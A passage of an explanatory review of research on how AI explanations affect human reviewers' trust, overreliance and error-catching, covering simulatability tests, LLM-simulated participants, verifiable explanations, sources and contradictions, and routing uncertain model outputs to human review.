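| Judge the meal | Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Judge the meal | Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Judge the meal | Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judge the meal | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

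People's preference reversed between the two tasks. On the real task, they preferred and trusted the ingredient list, although they were 15 points less accurate with it when the AI was wrong. Their scores on the proxy task did not show that difference. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They suggest that the proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making real decisions can skip it. A small follow-up supports this. It had 11 people talk aloud while judging the meals, which made them attend to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had on the proxy task.

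The ratings on the proxy task favoured the explanation that later exposed more errors, so the experiment doesn't show that proxy tasks always mislead. But with only two explanations to compare, even an uninformative measure would pick the better one half the time by luck.

### What ratings record

Buçinca and colleagues measured trust by asking people how much they agreed with the statement "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food". This measures their attitude to the system as a whole. Someone who follows all of its advice and someone who follows only its good advice could both answer 4 out of 5, so we can't tell from the rating whether people catch errors.

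A trust rating is more likely to predict accuracy when the AI is much better than its users, because people who trust it more may follow it more. On the real meal task, where people without help did far worse than the AI, accuracy was 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with explanations added. Explanations also raised average trust from 3.17 to 3.56 and made people rate the AI as more helpful. In this comparison, ratings and accuracy rose together. (The 6-point gain is less certain than its p-value of .02 suggests, because the test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent.)

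An explanation can raise trust in a bad model. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid the bias. Ratings of usefulness can also mislead. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment on beer reviews, explanations improved usefulness ratings but not accuracy.

Researchers still use ratings widely. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected ratings alongside measures of behaviour. Ratings used this way can help explain a result. Other studies use ratings as the outcome itself. For example, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines how explanations written by a language model affect people's perceived understanding and perceived trust.

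### Predicting the model's output

Tests of simulatability measure whether people can work out what a model will do. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person says what change to the input would alter the output.

Scores on these tests depend on both how well people know the model and how much calculation it requires. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave such tests to 1,000 people and found that accuracy fell as the number of operations needed to run the model rose.

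A series of four experiments with 3,800 people tested whether this knowledge helps with decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The simplest model used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another model used eight features. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same rounded predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

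The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of these four groups and in a fifth group without a model. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price. The ten ordinary apartments came first. One of the last two had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives a price of $1,516,000, which is far too high because the model does not account for how unusual it is for a one-bedroom apartment to have three bathrooms.

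People who saw the two-feature formula were better than the other groups at guessing the model's predictions (p < .001). But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions (p = .5), even though copying it would have made them more accurate. Better understanding of the model also did not help people catch its mistake on the three-bathroom apartment, where those who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who did not (p = .003).

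A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and seeing the formula no longer detectably affected how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting mistakes, but this effect was no longer detectable when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms.

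Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. The third experiment fits this idea, because people had to study each apartment before seeing any formula. The fourth experiment is weaker support, because telling people what is odd about an apartment would help no matter why they had overlooked it.

In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the two-feature formula gave first estimates closer to the model's prediction, even before seeing that prediction. They had probably learned the rule from earlier apartments and applied it themselves. In a sequential design, the model may therefore already have influenced a person's first answer.

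Simulatability is a good outcome to measure when the job is to predict what the model will do. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used this skill themselves when they chose the odd apartments by reading the formula and noticing how heavily it weighted bathrooms. An auditor looking for likely failures needs the same skill. Someone deciding about a particular case also has to notice when the case is unusual and know roughly what the right answer is.

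### Machine students

Computer programs can also take simulatability tests. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", the model being explained. The student gets explanations during training but not during the test, because an explanation could otherwise give away the teacher's answer, for instance by highlighting punctuation whenever that answer is "positive".

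Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, used the student's score to improve the explanations themselves. For film reviews, the procedure was:

1. Train the teacher on 25,000 reviews to label each as positive or negative.
2. Train the student on 500 to 2,000 reviews to give the teacher's labels and to attend to the words the explanation highlights.
3. Test the student on new reviews without explanations.
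4. Adjust the method that produces the explanations so that the student matches the teacher more often, and repeat.

In step 2, the student minimises

loss = disagreement with the teacher's labels + β × disagreement with its explanations

where β sets how much the explanations count. With 1,000 training reviews, students matched the teacher on 83.4% of new reviews without explanations, and on 92.6% with the learned ones. An established method called integrated gradients lowered the figure to 81.8%. For images, the learned explanations added only about 1.4 points, from 84.0% to 85.4%, with 4,500 training images.

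The comparisons with people tested only how the explanations looked. The learned highlights overlapped more with words that people had marked as important, and three volunteers ranked the learned image explanations as closest to how they would explain a similar decision. Neither result shows that the explanations would help a person predict the model's output or make a decision. People do not learn the way the student model can, by having a training algorithm push its attention towards the highlighted words across a thousand reviews.

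In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a program to answer the questions participants would be asked, using the same information. They propose using it to decide which explanations are worth testing with people. In one test, the program had to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output of the model being explained. In another, it had to determine whether that model's training data contained a particular error. GAM, in the table, is a kind of model that shows each feature's separate effect.

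| Shown with the data | Effect of a feature: program | Effect of a feature: people | Data error: program | Data error: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The human scores are imprecise because each group had only 20 people, but the large differences between explanations appeared in both columns. LIME was also best for both in a third test, forward simulation. A program that ranked the explanations at random would pick people's best option or pair in all three tests only about once in 72 tries.

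Like the rational benchmark, the program's score measures the information available, so it is better for ruling out explanations than for showing that people will benefit. Chen and colleagues warn against treating small differences or exact scores as predictions about people, because the program has no human biases. All three tests are also about the model, so they don't show whether the explanations would improve decisions about cases.

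### A simulated learner that missed the errors

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, built a simulated learner and checked it closely against people. They wanted to explain an image classifier that decides, for example, whether a photograph shows a barn or a flagpole. Their method selects a few example images according to how likely they are to lead the simulated learner to the classifier's answer, right or wrong:

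P(choosing the examples) ∝ P(learner gives the classifier's answer | photograph, examples)

In the experiment, 631 people predicted the classifier's answers. Those who saw no explanation were right 49.8% of the time. Those who saw helpful examples, with maps of the pixels that mattered, were right 55.0% of the time. People tended to assume that the classifier would see what they saw, and explanations weakened that assumption:

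| | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions when the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct predictions when the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

The overall gain depends on the mix of cases, and the researchers included two classifier errors for every correct answer. If the rates in the table held for a classifier that was right 90% of the time, explanations would lower the share of correct predictions from about 80% to 75%. Explanations would raise that share only if the classifier was wrong on more than about 36% of cases.

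The simulated learner predicted which examples would help people when the classifier was right (p < .0001), but not when it was wrong (p = .89). The simulated learner would therefore not have helped a designer choose examples that expose the classifier's errors.

### Language models as participants

A language model can read the same instructions as a participant and answer the same questions, so a simulated study takes little extra programming. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven language models in place of people. The models reproduced most of the original study's conclusions, but how closely they matched people depended on the model, its memory and how much its answers varied. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models to test explanations at a scale that would be impractical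 with people, and describes the results as an approximation that can motivate a human study.

Other comparisons are less encouraging. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found that it couldn't simulate them accurately because it showed signs of bias and lacked depth. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) reports that simulated behaviour also depends on the model's assigned persona, the prompt wording, the option order and the answer format.

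*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) notes that earlier work found a "hyper-accuracy distortion", meaning that simulated participants can be more accurate than people. This matters for research on explanations because a simulated reviewer who already knows the right answer does not need the AI's advice and will rarely be misled by it. As language models improve, they may become worse substitutes for people who make mistakes.

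*UnexpectedParrots* examines simulated participants' reasoning to see whether different groups would interpret a question in the same way, so that researchers can fix the wording before real people answer. This use needs less validation than replacing people with simulations, because real people still supply the results.

Before replacing an experiment with a simulation, researchers need to check the simulation against people on the outcome they care about. If that outcome is whether people catch errors, they should check cases where the AI is right separately from cases where it is wrong. Otherwise, the average could hide a failure like the one in Yang and colleagues' experiment. They should also include several explanations, some of them bad, because a simulation can easily match people by luck when there are only two.

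Researchers should choose the language model and prompt before they see the human results. Otherwise, they could keep adjusting the prompt until the model's answers match the human ones. New experiments are also a better check than published ones, which may be described in the model's training data.

A language model's agreement with students and researchers is weak evidence of how nurses or loan officers would respond to explanations. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) compared language-model judges with 38 people, mainly researchers and students. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) recruited 28 university students and researchers in training, most of whom used language models often.

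### Effort, confidence and willingness to use a tool

Some of these measures are worth reporting for their own sake. If two explanations lead to equally good decisions, the one that tires people less is better. On Buçinca and colleagues' proxy task, people rated the ingredient list as slightly more demanding than the similar meals (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5).

Willingness to use a tool matters when people are free to ignore it. Suppose one tool raises its users' accuracy by 6 points but only half the staff use it, while another raises accuracy by 4 points and 90% use it. Across all staff, the first raises average accuracy by 3 points and the second by 3.6. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues make a similar case for simple models, which improved on unaided estimates about as much as complex ones and may be easier to get people to adopt. Actual use is better evidence of willingness than a questionnaire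 about intentions.

Confidence is worth measuring as an outcome when it affects what people do next, such as whether a doctor asks for a second opinion. It is well calibrated if people are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. If an explanation raises average confidence from 75% to 90% while accuracy stays at 75%, people will ask for help less often than they should.

### Reporting time with accuracy

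How much time an explanation may take depends on the setting. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a decision at a patient's bedside with a scientist who can spend hours on a model's output. Suppose that an explanation makes reviewers slower but more accurate:

| | Prediction only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 84% |
| Average time per case | 60 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Errors per 100 cases | 20 | 16 |
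| Time per 100 cases | 100 minutes | 125 minutes |
| Right decisions per hour | 48 | 40 |

Right decisions per hour is a poor measure of careful work, so the last row is weak evidence that the explanation is harmful. Someone who guessed the answer to a yes-or-no case every five seconds would make about 360 right decisions an hour and about 360 wrong ones.

It is more useful to divide the extra time by the number of errors avoided:

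time per error avoided = (125 − 100) minutes / (20 − 16) errors = 6.25 minutes

The explanation is worth using if avoiding an error is worth more than 6.25 minutes of a reviewer's work. That may be true for a hospital but not for a website checking hotel reviews, so a study should report accuracy and time separately as well as their ratio, with an interval for each. If the 4-point gain could plausibly be zero, the reviewer time per error avoided has no upper limit.

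The extra time alone might also explain the gain. Reviewers who saw only the prediction might reach 84% if they also spent 75 seconds on each case. A third group, required to spend the same time without the explanation, would separate the effect of the explanation from that of the extra time.

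## Explanations that let people verify an answer

An explanation saves a reviewer work if checking it is easier than solving the case. This idea underlies Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify whether a particular answer is correct.

Their main example is a maze, where the AI says whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. Someone who sees only "yes" can trust the AI, ignore it, or solve the maze. If the AI also highlights a path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. They then have to solve only the mazes where the path fails, so the team can do better than either partner even if the AI makes more errors than the person.

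Many problems in computer science are harder to solve than to check. Suppose you have to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can take a very long time, but you can check a proposed one by looking at each connection once.

Even in a maze, a highlighted path can confirm that there is a way out, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none. A path also helps less if the maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, because a path to the recommended exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each of the three.

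In recidivism prediction, the AI predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again and shows how much weight it gave to features such as age. A person can confirm the defendant's age and find the weights sensible but still not know whether the prediction is right, because the outcome hasn't happened yet and depends partly on things that the features don't include.

The same form of explanation can let people check the answer to one question but not another. For example, people can confirm where Einstein was born by reading a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia. But if the highlighted part of a film review praises the special effects, they still can't tell whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

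Feature weights can still expose an error. If a model diagnoses lung cancer because of a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good grounds to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld argue that this seldom helps, because models often make mistakes for plausible reasons and sometimes reach right answers for bad ones. A person who rejects an answer because the model's reason was bad also has to solve the case from scratch.

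To support the theory, they sorted 29 results from earlier studies:

| Does the explanation allow verification? | Results | Did the team achieve synergy? |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but people who saw only predictions and confidence did too |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

The five successes are a maze task and four question-answering tasks. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the tasks differ in other ways. Multiple-choice questions about long documents appear in both the first and last rows. The rationale was fixed in the study without synergy and interactive in the study with it, so the interaction may explain the different results. In some of the 21 results, the AI was also far better than people, which makes synergy hard to achieve even with a useful explanation.

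### The cost of checking

A better test keeps the task the same and varies how hard the explanation is to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) did this with mazes and a simulated AI in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of solving or checking a case against what they stand to gain, and accept the AI's answer if the effort isn't worth it.

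For example, suppose a right answer earns 10 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. A person who accepts every AI answer earns an average of 8 cents per question with no effort. Getting every answer right earns 10 cents per question, so the extra effort is worthwhile only if the person would do it for less than 2 cents.

- In an easy maze, solving takes 1 cent of effort. People will solve it with or without an explanation, so the explanation can't reduce overreliance.
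- In a hard maze, solving takes 4 cents of effort, and people who see only the answer will accept it. If tracing a highlighted path takes 1 cent, then checking, plus solving the 20% of mazes where the path fails, takes 1.8 cents on average. People who see the path will therefore check it.
- If the reward rises to 40 cents, getting every answer right earns 8 cents more than accepting everything. Now even the hard maze is worth solving without help.

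The results followed this pattern. The five studies had 731 participants in total. The study sizes below add up to more than that, so some people must count in more than one study.

| Study | Participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Difficulty of the maze | Explanations made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes and reduced it in harder ones |
| 2 and 3 | 340 and 286 | Effort needed to understand the explanation | The easier the explanation, the more it reduced overreliance |
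| 4 | 114 | Payment for a right answer | Higher payment reduced overreliance |
| 5 | 76 | Difficulty of mazes and explanations | People put a higher money value on explanations that were easy to understand, and on explanations for harder mazes |

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. On the LSAT questions, for instance, people had to read a written argument as well as the passage. This plausibly explains some null results, but not all of them. Highlighted words in a hotel review take almost no effort to read but still leave people unable to tell whether the review is fake, so an explanation must also be conclusive enough to be worth checking.

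Designers can also use "cognitive forcing", which makes people think even when it doesn't seem worth the effort, for example by making them wait for the AI's advice or decide before they see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs with ordinary explanations and found that forcing significantly reduced overreliance. However, people tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Forcing also helped people more if they had a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking.

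Vasconcelos and colleagues note that forcing also made people follow correct advice less often. One would expect this if forcing makes people more reluctant to accept advice but doesn't give them a better way to judge it. Fok and Weld suggest combining forcing with explanations that people can check, so that people can use the extra thought to check them.

Without prompting, people may hardly look at an explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), online workers predicted whether university students would drop out. For each of 15 students, the workers made a first prediction, saw an AI's advice, and then made a final prediction. The AI was right on 11 of the 15. In 44.8% of cases, the 283 participants included in the analysis spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation.

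As a test, the researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation that told readers to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who saw that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction. However, this was the easiest case, and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. People generally spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

People save effort by skimming explanations for answers they already believe, as the cost-benefit account predicts. But they will then seldom notice errors they share with the AI, such as those on the 10 questions that both got wrong in the earlier example.

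### Help without verification

Guo, Ustun and Hullman reply that Fok and Weld's condition is too narrow. An explanation computed from the case can't tell an ideal decision-maker anything new, so its value lies in helping real people use the information they already have. It may do that without revealing the answer. To show the difference, they split the theoretic value of an explanation into two parts, where z is the explanation and x is the full case:

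independent value = R(z) − R_∅

contextual value = R(x) − R(z)

The independent value is what an ideal agent could gain from the explanation alone, and the contextual value is what it could gain by then looking at the case. An explanation that is enough to determine the answer has high independent value. An explanation with low independent value can still be useful if it prompts people to examine the case better. For example, telling a doctor that a model is often wrong gives no information about the particular case, but it may lead the doctor to rely on what the patient said.

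Suppose that an AI is right 80% of the time and a person is right 70% of the time. In 80% of cases, the AI's explanation mentions sensible features, and the AI is right in 90% of those. In the other 20%, the explanation looks odd, and the AI is right in only 40%. A person who follows the AI when the explanation looks sensible, and otherwise relies on their own judgement, is right in

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%

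of cases. The team achieves synergy although nobody has verified a single answer.

Fok and Weld's lung scan example works the same way, so both sides agree that an explanation can let people verify an answer. Fok and Weld think this is rare in practice. Guo, Ustun and Hullman would estimate for each task how much an explanation could add to what people already know.

A small study gives the reply some support. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they worked with two kinds of explanation. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant decided 16 cases alone, then saw them again with the AI's predictions. Eight predictions came with feature weights from LIME. The other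 eight came with the two most similar past cases, including the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The AI was right on 10 of the 16 cases.

With similar cases, people scored about 71% on both tasks, better than their own 60% or so and better than the AI. With feature weights, they scored 61% on incomes and 64% on biographies. Adding up the published counts for both tasks shows where the difference arose:

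| | People alone | With feature weights | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 70% | 88% | 88% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 44% | 21% | 44% |

When the AI was right, people improved by the same amount with feature weights as with similar cases. But with feature weights, they lost half of their ability to answer correctly when the AI was wrong, while with similar cases they kept it.

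Similar cases don't let people verify an answer, because one truck driver's income doesn't determine another's. A person who copied the true answer from the most similar case would have been right only 60% to 63% of the time. But similar cases could show that the AI did poorly on cases like the one being decided. In 23 of the 78 decisions where the AI was wrong, it had also been wrong about both similar cases. People gave the right answer in 20 of those 23 decisions, but in only 14 of the other 55. When the AI was right, it had never been wrong about both similar cases.

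The think-aloud recordings suggest three ways in which people came to overrule the AI:

- They had a strong view of the answer. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods are well paid and ignored a prediction that said otherwise.
- They knew something about the features, and the explanation conflicted with it.
- They saw signs that the AI was unreliable on this kind of case.

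Similar cases supported all three, partly because people could look at the case itself first and the similar cases later. Highlighted words appeared within the biography and steered people's reading. One participant said highlights made them "think less".

The study is limited evidence for either side. It had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so it can't show how much the similar cases added. Most participants had graduate degrees and experience with machine learning. The researchers also chose extra cases that the AI got wrong. On the full test data, the two models were right 80.8% and 75.4% of the time. If people had been as accurate with similar cases on that data as they were in the study, they would have scored about 81% and 76%, almost the same as the models.

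Even so, the results are evidence against the claim that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the answer. An explanation can also help by warning people that the AI is unreliable on a particular kind of case, although showing the AI's confidence might give the same warning with less reading.

### Rationales, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied how rationales, sources and contradictions affect how people use a language model's answers. They first watched 16 participants use ChatGPT in June 2024 to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9. Participants were slightly more confident when they accepted a wrong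 answer (6.15 on a seven-point scale) than when they accepted a right one (5.97).

In a second round, participants tried follow-up prompts to ChatGPT such as "Explain step by step" or "I think you are wrong. Try again", but gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases.

Sources looked more useful. Across both rounds, people answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in 7 of those cases they had checked a source. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. One participant accepted its answer, then checked a source and noticed the mistake. But people also accepted a wrong answer 4 times despite checking sources.

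Contradictions also helped participants verify answers. ChatGPT gave one participant 2008 as the year Tesla launched its first car, and later gave 2006. The participant then checked each fact separately and arrived at the right answer. People can notice a contradiction without outside knowledge, so contradictions are one of the few ways to find errors in a written rationale from the text alone.

Kim and colleagues then tested these features in a larger controlled experiment. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta, which was right on half of them. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Some explanations of wrong answers contained contradictions. The three features had different effects:

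- Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong.
- Sources made people rely less on wrong answers.
- Contradictions in an explanation also made people rely less on wrong answers.

Sources had an effect even though people clicked on one only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that the benefit may have come more from the sources' credibility than from their content. That could explain why people trusted right answers more, but not why they accepted fewer wrong ones. The minority who clicked may also have caught enough errors to change the average. The researchers had made sure that the linked pages were accurate, so anyone who read one could discover that Theta was wrong. Real links are less dependable. In the ChatGPT sessions, some didn't open and others were unrelated to the answer.

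Sources were much easier to read in Warren and colleagues' own fact-checking experiment, published in January 2026, where participants could open two evidence documents within the page with a click. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only 3 never opened any. The experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that people are much more willing to check evidence when they don't have to leave the page and search a website for the relevant passage.

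Participants also said that they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other kind of information. The figures for each group show how little the written rationales changed people's use of the AI's predictions:

| | Used right predictions | Used wrong predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 73% | 36% | 37 points |
| Rationale for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
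| Rationale for the model's uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 39 points |

Warren and colleagues conclude that rationales need not cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. Their results are consistent with that, but every group could see the evidence, so the experiment can't show whether rationales would have caused overreliance without it.

The results are also hard to compare with those of other studies because participants chose between using the AI's prediction and an option to "do more research". The researchers offered that option because people in a pilot, who were asked to judge whether each claim was true, often read the evidence and ignored the AI. Someone who picks it when the AI is wrong has avoided an error but may not have found the right answer. The pilot also suggests that people may not need the AI's prediction once they have the evidence.

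Evidence can also persuade people for bad reasons. In one study, participants saw evidence without source names, so they guessed which sources were respectable, and some took statistics as a sign of respectability. A cited document helps people verify an answer only if they can tell whether the document is trustworthy and whether it supports the answer.

### When the answer is right and the explanation is wrong

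A flaw in an explanation can usefully warn people that the AI's answer is wrong, but it becomes a problem when the answer is right. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with 136 people who had some knowledge of birds. A test divided them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each person identified 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI that was right about six of them.

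Half of the explanations didn't fit the AI's answer. Some participants saw written descriptions, and the wrong ones gave the species a feature it doesn't have, such as a grey head. Others saw the three most similar photographs from the training data, and the wrong sets showed mostly other species. In one case, the AI correctly identified a Nashville warbler, but the photographs showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart.

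Mismatched photographs made non-experts more likely to reject good advice. Their RAIR, the rate at which they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, was 26 points lower than with matching photographs. Experts' RAIR was 16 points lower, which could be chance (p = .10). Wrong descriptions changed non-experts' RAIR by only 3 points, perhaps because they didn't know the species well enough to spot the mistake.

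When the AI named the wrong species, showing experts three photographs of that species persuaded more of them to abandon a correct answer. Experts who had first given the right answer kept it only 29% of the time when the photographs matched the AI's answer, compared with 57% when they didn't.

People therefore trusted the AI less when the photographs were mismatched, whether or not it was right. Mismatches were equally common when the AI was right and when it was wrong, because Morrison and colleagues had chosen equal numbers of each combination, so a mismatch was not a good reason to trust it less. In Chen and colleagues' study, by contrast, two failures on similar cases appeared only when the AI was wrong. This may be why similar examples helped people in that study and misled them in Morrison and colleagues'. Before showing people an explanation, developers can use past cases to check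 how much more often it looks wrong when the answer is wrong than when it is right.

### Text that persuades without helping people check

Explanations can also change people's minds without giving them better grounds for a decision. A wrong answer can come with as much explanation as a right one, yet one participant in the first part of Kim and colleagues' research said that the more explanation ChatGPT could give, "the more I would be able to rely on it".

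Spillner and colleagues measured how often people switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with their own. They presented the importance of each feature as highlights, a bar chart or written text. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with text as without an explanation, although the estimate is very imprecise (95% interval 2.0 to 21.7). The text and no-explanation groups also took part in different rounds of the study, with different versions of the AI, so the text may not explain the whole difference.

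Comparing right and wrong advice within the text group avoids that problem:

| People who read text explanations | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

People without experience switched about three-quarters of the time whether or not the AI was right, so the text persuaded them without helping them tell when it was right. People with experience were harder to persuade and somewhat better at choosing when to switch. The analysis was exploratory and only 74 people read the texts, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

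People who saw an explanation took about four times as long over their final decision as people who saw none, but the extra time did not protect them either. People may take longer because they are checking an answer carefully, or just because there is a lot to read.

### What a study of verification should record

Besides the errors people catch and the right answers they reject, a study of verification should record the time per check and which sources people open, with every figure split by whether the AI was right. Suppose that reviewers check 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. One group sees a written rationale, and the other sees the rationale with a link to the source:

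| | Rationale | Rationale and source |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 6 of 20 (30%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Right answers rejected | 4 of 80 (5%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
| Time per check when the AI was wrong | 35 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Time per check when the AI was right | 25 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Source opened when the AI was wrong | – | 80% |
| Source opened when the AI was right | – | 50% |

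The source helps reviewers catch eight more errors, but they also reject two more correct answers and spend about 32 minutes longer, or 4 minutes for each extra error caught. A study that reported only the average time and the share of answers accepted would leave out most of this.

Researchers should also record what people do after they reject an answer. In a maze task with two possible answers, rejecting one leaves only the other, but a person who rejects the AI's wrong answer to an open question may replace it with a wrong answer of their own, or may still have to do all the research.

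Recording which sources people open helps show why an explanation worked. If reviewers catch more errors only on the cases where they opened the source, they probably found the errors by reading it, although they may have opened it because they already suspected a mistake. A stronger test would randomly assign reviewers to receive either working links or only the names of the same sources. If both groups caught the same number of errors, the links would not have helped reviewers catch more.

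## Sending uncertain outputs to people for checking

Few organisations can afford to have people check everything a model produces, even when each check is quick. Many therefore have people check only the outputs the model is least sure of, an approach that researchers call selective prediction or learning to defer. It has four steps:

1. The model produces an output and a confidence score.
2. The system compares the score with a threshold. It accepts outputs above the threshold and sends the rest to a person.
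3. The person examines the output, often with an explanation or some evidence, and accepts or corrects it.
4. The system records the model's answer for the outputs it accepted and the person's answer for the others.

The score may be a classifier's predicted probability or a language model's rating of its own answer. A system can also run the same question through a language model many times and count how often the answers agree.

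Like a person's confidence, a model's score is well calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Coverage is the share of outputs that the system accepts without review. The review budget is the number or share of outputs that people have time to check.

How much calibration matters depends on how the designer sets the threshold. If people can review only 200 outputs, the designer sends the 200 with the lowest scores, so only the order of the scores matters. Overstating every score by 10 points doesn't change which outputs are sent. But if the designer sends every output scored below 80%, the same overstatement lets through outputs that have only a 70% chance of being right.

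Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, applied the method to photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, where the question was whether each photograph showed an animal. Their model gave each photograph x a score m(x) between 0 (no animal) and 1 (animal), so the uncertain photographs were in the middle:

send x to a person if θ₁ ≤ m(x) ≤ θ₂

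They chose θ₁ and θ₂ to maximise the accuracy of the combined answers while limiting the share of photographs sent to people. With about 1% sent, they estimated that reviewers would need at most 3 hours a month, compared with 302 hours to label every photograph. The model was right on 57.7% of the photographs sent to people and 97.8% of the rest.

The outputs a model is least confident about aren't always the best ones to review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer can fix the error, how much the error matters and what the review costs. Suppose one output has a 40% chance of being wrong and reviewers can fix a tenth of such errors, while another has a 20% chance and reviewers can fix three-quarters. Reviewing the first fixes 0.04 errors on average, and reviewing the second fixes 0.15.

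### One thousand outputs

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and people have time to review 200. The 200 outputs with the lowest confidence contain 60 of the errors. Coverage is 80%, and the 800 accepted outputs contain the other 40 errors.

| | Outputs | Errors before review | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted automatically | 800 | 40 | – | – | 95% |
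| Reviewed without an explanation | 200 | 60 | 42 | 14 | 84% |
| Reviewed with an explanation | 200 | 60 | 30 | 7 | 81.5% |

Without an explanation, reviewers fix 42 errors and change 14 right answers to wrong ones, which raises accuracy over all 1,000 outputs from 90% to 92.8%. The explanation in this example makes reviewers accept more of the model's outputs. They change only 7 right answers to wrong ones but also fix only 30 errors, so accuracy is 92.3%.

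Even perfect reviewers could not raise accuracy above 96%, because they never see 40 of the errors. To go higher, the designer would need a bigger review budget or a score that ranks errors better.

Explanations can also use up the time available for review. If each review takes 3 minutes, people can finish 200 in 10 hours. Adding 30 seconds per review for an explanation reduces that to 171.

### Testing reviewers on the cases they will receive

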